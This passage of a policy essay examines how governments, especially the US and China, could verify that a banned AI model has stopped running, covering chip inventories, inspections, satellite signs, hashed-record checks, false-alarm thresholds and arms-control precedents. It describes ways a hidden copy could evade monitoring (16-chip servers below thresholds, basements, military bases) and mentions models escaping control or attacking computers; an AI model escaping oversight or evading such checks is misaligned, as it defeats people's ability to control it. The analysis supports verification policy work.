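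An error of 1 percent would be very good by today's standards. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction to one company's figures, which had inflated Epoch's estimate of the world total by about 5 percent, or a million H100-equivalents. Inspectors with access to sales records and server rooms should do much better than outsiders. But to rule out a single copy, they would have to account for all but 15 of 2 million chips and know that nobody had reported working chips as scrapped.

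### Inspections, building plans and informants

Once satellites, power records or a gap in the inventory have pointed to a building, inspectors can go in to determine whether it holds a copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could begin immediately, because they need no new technology. Short notice matters more here than it did at Yongbyon, because servers are much easier to move than a reactor. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, and two people with a van could take it away within an hour.

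Inspectors also need some idea of where to go. If a country had 10,000 buildings that might hold a few servers and the agreement allowed 100 inspections a year, a randomly chosen building would have a 1 percent chance of being inspected that year. The number of inspections would also be hard to negotiate. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests required, according to War on the Rocks. Each side's figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

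Building plans can narrow the search for large sites. Baker and colleagues include checks of designs and suppliers' records among their options. A building labeled as cold storage would deserve a visit if its plans showed a 10 MW power supply and no loading dock. Comparing documents with photographs has worked at a known site. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Plans are less useful for finding a single rack, because the operator would need no new building and might not file any.

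People may know about an undeclared site that inspectors have no other way to find. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering them rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report it. They cite an American program that pays people who expose securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million. They expect a determined state to stop its employees from contacting a foreign inspector, so they propose regular in-person interviews to give every employee a chance to talk.

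The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the site. If each insider had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 insiders would have about a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and a project with five would have about a 5 percent chance. A large data center needs builders, electricians and guards, but two or three trusted technicians could look after two servers, so both leaks and interviews are less likely to reveal a small site.

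### What a declared site gives away from outside

Remote methods are more useful at a site whose location the verifier already knows. Epoch AI has followed a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia by satellite since builders cleared the land in 2023. It now has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains how the researchers judge which buildings are running. Spinning fans leave colored smears in the images, and water vapor sometimes hangs over working cooling towers. In March 2026 they saw vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, some of Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

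The same signs could help a verifier check a data center that was supposed to have shut down completely. Moving fans on a closed building would justify an immediate inspection. Motionless fans would be weaker evidence that it had shut down, because a few servers might need only a small air conditioner. The verifier would also need frequent images, but Epoch AI's page on the site lists only seven high-resolution ones.

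Outside signals can also help check an operator's declared chip count. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Memphis site, whose published capacity was 300 MW. That is precise enough to reveal an undeclared hall, but not a few undeclared racks. Like power readings, these signals do not show which model is running at a site that remains open.

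### What the Oxford group thinks states could verify

Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, assessed whether states could verify several kinds of agreement, both immediately and after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They judged that states could not verify rules on what data centers compute in 2025, but expect that states could after those five years. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, they expect only limited verification even then.

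They reached these conclusions while deliberately making the problem hard. They assumed that:

- developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing could do
- armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work
- agreements might have to cover even that secret work

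The plan combines monitoring hardware similar to the gateway with a neutral data center for checking confidential records. By the plan's estimate, equipment separate from the AI chips might take only months to design and install with a focused effort. The plan also depends on governments being willing to pay for it and let inspectors in.

The plan relies mainly on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and this is the part most open to challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if nobody can find hidden sites, an agreement covers only the computing that states choose to disclose. They expect this part of verification to fail first as dangerous models come to need less hardware. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a state actively conceals it.

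An existing model can already run on very little hardware. The strictest of eight proposals compared would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. One 8-bit copy running on two servers, with 16 H100s in total, would fall just outside that rule, and a 4-bit copy would need only half as many chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests. But the search would have to cover millions of chips already sold, and missing one server in a basement would be enough to leave a copy running. The five-year forecast by Harack and colleagues is therefore much more convincing for rules on large data centers than for a promise that one model has stopped everywhere.

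## Distrust between the United States and China

Inspectors can search for hidden copies only where a government lets them in. The United States and China would find inspections especially hard to accept, because each would be opening its data centers to its main rival in AI. By early December 2026, they had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but neither appeared to have accepted any form of verification.

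### What the two governments have agreed

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China most wanted to discuss them.

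China gave no immediate answer but agreed within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted statement mentions inspections or any other check. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

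Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

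Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but he mentioned no way to check this in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

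The alert channel could still help if a foreign model attacked a country's computers. The developer's government could use it to say which model was responsible and that the model had stopped running, but the attacked country would have no way to confirm this.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends modest cooperation, such as sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. That would give officials and researchers practice in working together, but it would not let either country see what the other's data centers are running.

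### Nvidia's summons over the H20

China has already objected to chip tracking, which verification might use. In the summer of 2025, American officials were considering software or physical changes that would make AI chips easier to track. In late July, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to discuss those plans and other alleged security risks in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

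The summons shows that a tool can meet distrust from the start if one rival designs it to enforce export controls against the other. It is not evidence that the H20 had a back door, and Nvidia denies building any. The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for the same purpose. Even if the technology worked perfectly, China would have little reason to later accept evidence from that system as neutral proof that a model had stopped running.

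### A joint paper on verification

Researchers from both countries have tried a more cooperative approach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published through the Safe AI Forum five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, they could replace "AI should remain under control," which is too vague to check, with "this model is not running at this site."

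Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For checking that a model has stopped running, inspections and staff interviews fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and guarantee processors under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

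The United States and China might do joint research on verification so that both trust the results. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit it with helping progress on arms control despite the rivalry. But joint work can be slow. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

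### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

A state may want to keep inspectors out even if it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to meet two requirements. It must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if:

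least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that is safe to allow

Only a detection chance above 20 percent would deter the state in the earlier example. Suppose inspections that thorough would also reveal how the state's best developer trains its models, so the state will allow only inspections with at most a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation. No level of monitoring would then satisfy both sides.

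Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying. The monitoring would not have to be perfect. The model also implies that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. By the same logic, a ban on large-scale use of an AI model would be easier to agree on than a ban on every copy.

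One assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI poorly. They assume that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal its new weapons to gain bargaining power. But a state that secretly runs a banned AI model to break into foreign computers would prefer to keep it hidden, so the verifier would have to rely more on detection.

Iraq's history shows how badly a government's refusal to allow inspections can mislead other governments. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Access that could have shown Iraq's compliance would also have exposed his security arrangements. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

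Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships partly because spies could easily see them being built. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, since civilian factories could switch to military production and inspections would have revealed military weaknesses. A working data center poses the same problem, because its chips can switch from serving a bank to serving an intelligence agency within a day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such mixed uses affect cooperation between states.

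### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, where they might also have spied. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually left underground tests out of the ban.

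Scientists could help choose better sites to inspect, but no expert could have settled the number of inspections, because only governments could decide how much risk to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. Three inspections would give a 3 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and seven would give a 7 percent chance. With three inspections, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 33 times the gain from the test to deter it. With seven, it would have to be more than about 14 times the gain.

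Opponents of the test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. Opponents of an agreement on AI would have an easier argument, because a single copy of a model can run on one or two servers in a basement. No inspection system could satisfy opponents who insisted on ruling out hidden copies that small.

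Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI systems that are good at spotting violations are also good at working out secrets from harmless-looking data. Reports of when chips are in use might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyze them later with better tools. An inspected state that fears this discloses less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics within the rival state then demand more access, which makes the inspected state even more worried about espionage.

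Daley's argument is plausible, but it does not always hold. Coe and Vaynman find that better satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach an arms agreement in 1972, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite without permission, so neither had to open its bases. Daley's argument applies more to data that a state hands over voluntarily, which is most of what a verifier would need from a working data center.

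### How much a hash or a yes-or-no answer gives away

Network taps and sealed auditing rooms are designed to avoid this problem by revealing very little to the verifier. A good precedent is the negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. American officials later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also came to see inspections as less dangerous than its military had claimed, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

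A hash of a customer's request doesn't reveal its content, but the number of hashes may reveal how busy the site is. A site producing 200 million tokens per second, with 150 tokens per hash, would send the verifier about 1.3 million hashes per second. If that number doubled during a military crisis, the verifier might guess that the crisis was the reason. The prover could hide short-term changes by releasing the hashes on a fixed schedule. To hide the total, it would also have to send dummy traffic, and the auditors would need to check this traffic too.

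Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a verifier that receives thousands of them might learn which servers fail most often or when the operator replaces its software. Daley wants researchers to test what a system leaks over repeated questions, and what a rival could learn by combining the answers with satellite images or other data. The inspected state should also be able to check what the verifier has collected and kept. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not show a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

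These designs greatly reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy in routine checks at a declared site. They help less in searches for hidden copies, because an inspector who opens a server room in an undeclared building will see whatever is there. They also protect secrets less once a check fails and the verifier asks for more information.

### When a check fails

A rerun may fail to match the record because the operator ran a banned model, but also because a chip was faulty or someone recorded the wrong software version. If every mismatch counted as a violation, honest operators would soon be wrongly accused.

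Suppose the verifier checks 3,200 records a day at a site with 10,000 chips, and one honest record in 10,000 fails by accident. Suppose too that the operator could be running one hidden copy of the banned model on 16 of those chips and reporting its work as an approved model's. If so, about 0.16 percent of the records would be false, and this example assumes that a false record always fails when checked.

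| | Honest site | Site with one hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 27% | More than 99% |
| Chance of at least five failures in a day | About 1 in 47,000 | 63% |

If a single failure triggered an alarm, the honest site would have a false alarm on about 100 days a year. If it took five failures, the site would have one about once in 130 years, and the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of detecting the hidden copy within three days.

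The result depends heavily on how often honest records fail by accident. If one in 100 did, the honest site would average 32 failures a day and the cheating site about 37, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 30 days, the totals would be about 960 and 1,110. That difference would be hard to explain by chance, but only if both governments had already agreed on the normal failure rate.

A faulty software update might also cause hundreds of failures in one afternoon, far above any sensible threshold. If 100 monitored sites each had one such update a year and one other site set off an alarm by cheating, only one of the 101 sites with alarms would be guilty. Coe and Vaynman find that a modest rate of false alarms does not ruin a deal, but as the rate rises, states have less reason to comply because they may be punished anyway.

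An alarm should therefore lead first to the agreed steps of disclosure that Cankaya recommends. They could look like this, each with a deadline:

1. Computers from both sides, and a third party if possible, rerun the failed records to rule out an error in the verifier's equipment.
2. The prover supplies more records from the same servers, along with their software versions and repair logs.
3. If the failures remain unexplained, inspectors visit and test the servers involved.
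4. A joint body decides whether the cause was a fault, a violation or still unknown.

Most false alarms should end at the first two steps, which can take place inside the sealed auditing room. The visit is more sensitive because a verifier might exaggerate its suspicions to get into the building. The parties would probably have to negotiate a yearly limit on visits, as the superpowers did in 1963. They would also have to decide how to treat a refused visit. The agreement could let a state offer other evidence first, such as a wipe of the servers in question, but repeated refusals would have to count as a breach.

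Even a confirmed violation may not show who was responsible. The government might have ordered it, an employee might have run the model secretly, or a foreign hacker might have broken in and used the chips. The simplest rule would hold each government responsible for every monitored site on its territory, whoever used it. The response to a violation could still depend on whether the government stopped it and helped the investigation.

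### Who would inspect, and where

If the United States demanded that China stop running an AI model, it would probably have to let China inspect American data centers in return. Even if both sides made the same number of visits, Chinese inspectors would start with more information, because outsiders can learn a lot about American sites from permits, company statements and the press. During the Cold War, the United States likewise thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, which was one reason it wanted inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

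An American company would also be nervous about Chinese officials walking past its customers' servers, and a Chinese company would feel the same about American officials. A neutral inspector would work only if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep their secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq, so making the inspectors international would not reassure China by itself.

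Daley suggests a technical secretariat that the states govern jointly. It would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with chip inventories and request "managed access" when something looked wrong. Managed access usually lets the host take precautions, such as covering unrelated equipment or limiting the inspectors' route. Daley designed the secretariat to monitor large training runs, but it could use the same methods to check that a model has stopped running. Its staff could work in mixed teams, with each country's experts checking the other's tests.

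Military sites are the hardest to include in a verification agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring because access might have helped the United States choose targets. They also argue that a deal with such gaps may still be worthwhile. Harack and colleagues similarly expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

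Foreign inspectors' lack of access to military bases would leave a large gap in verifying that a model had been stopped, because a state could move one copy to a server on a base. The parties could agree to ban military use too, but they would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

### What would follow a breach

At Yongbyon, inspectors raised the alarm quickly, but the UN Security Council took months to express concern. Daley argues that states should agree beforehand on responses that escalate gradually, for example from more intensive inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets.

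After a government says it has stopped a model, a small unexplained gap in the records might justify checking a larger sample and making another visit. If an employee had run a copy without permission, the government could shut it down, prosecute the employee and accept extra checks. If the government itself had secretly kept the model running, that would call for a much stronger response, because it would have broken its promise deliberately.

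The threat of punishment also has to be believable. Wu recalls that China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, cutting supplies to the United States and other countries. A government that would hurt its own industries by punishing a breach might look for reasons to call the breach an accident.

### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work despite the distrust. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible but argues that governments should make cheating detectable and the consequences severe enough that complying is the better choice. This follows the same reasoning as the deterrence formula, and it requires much less of inspectors than proving that no copy exists.

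Under Wagman's proposal, Washington and Beijing would only have to agree on dangers that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. They would not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military use. They would choose warning signs in advance and, when those signs appeared, slow or pause specified work, which could include stopping a particular model. Agreeing on the signs early would also make it harder for either government to claim that a demand to stop was just an attempt to hold it back.

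In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Under their proposal, Washington would give up throttling in return for an agreed pace of AI development. This could give China a reason to negotiate, but pressure that makes a government sign a deal does not make it willing to admit inspectors. The pressure may even strengthen the suspicion that the inspections are another American weapon.

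The leverage the United States gets from chips may also be shrinking. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new limits as a threat to the two countries' improved relations.

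Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more narrowly that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to an agreement, and that they did not seem to be.

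History does not support the strongest form of Trachtenberg's argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements while pursuing opposite aims. War on the Rocks also describes arms control as possible when relations are tense. The narrower objection, that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, is harder to answer. Daley agrees with it and adds that a country confident of gaining a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring.

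The United States and China may share an interest in stopping some models but not others. Both governments would have reason to stop a model that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking computers in both countries. If the United States asked China to switch off its best model while American developers kept theirs running, China would have no comparable reason to agree.
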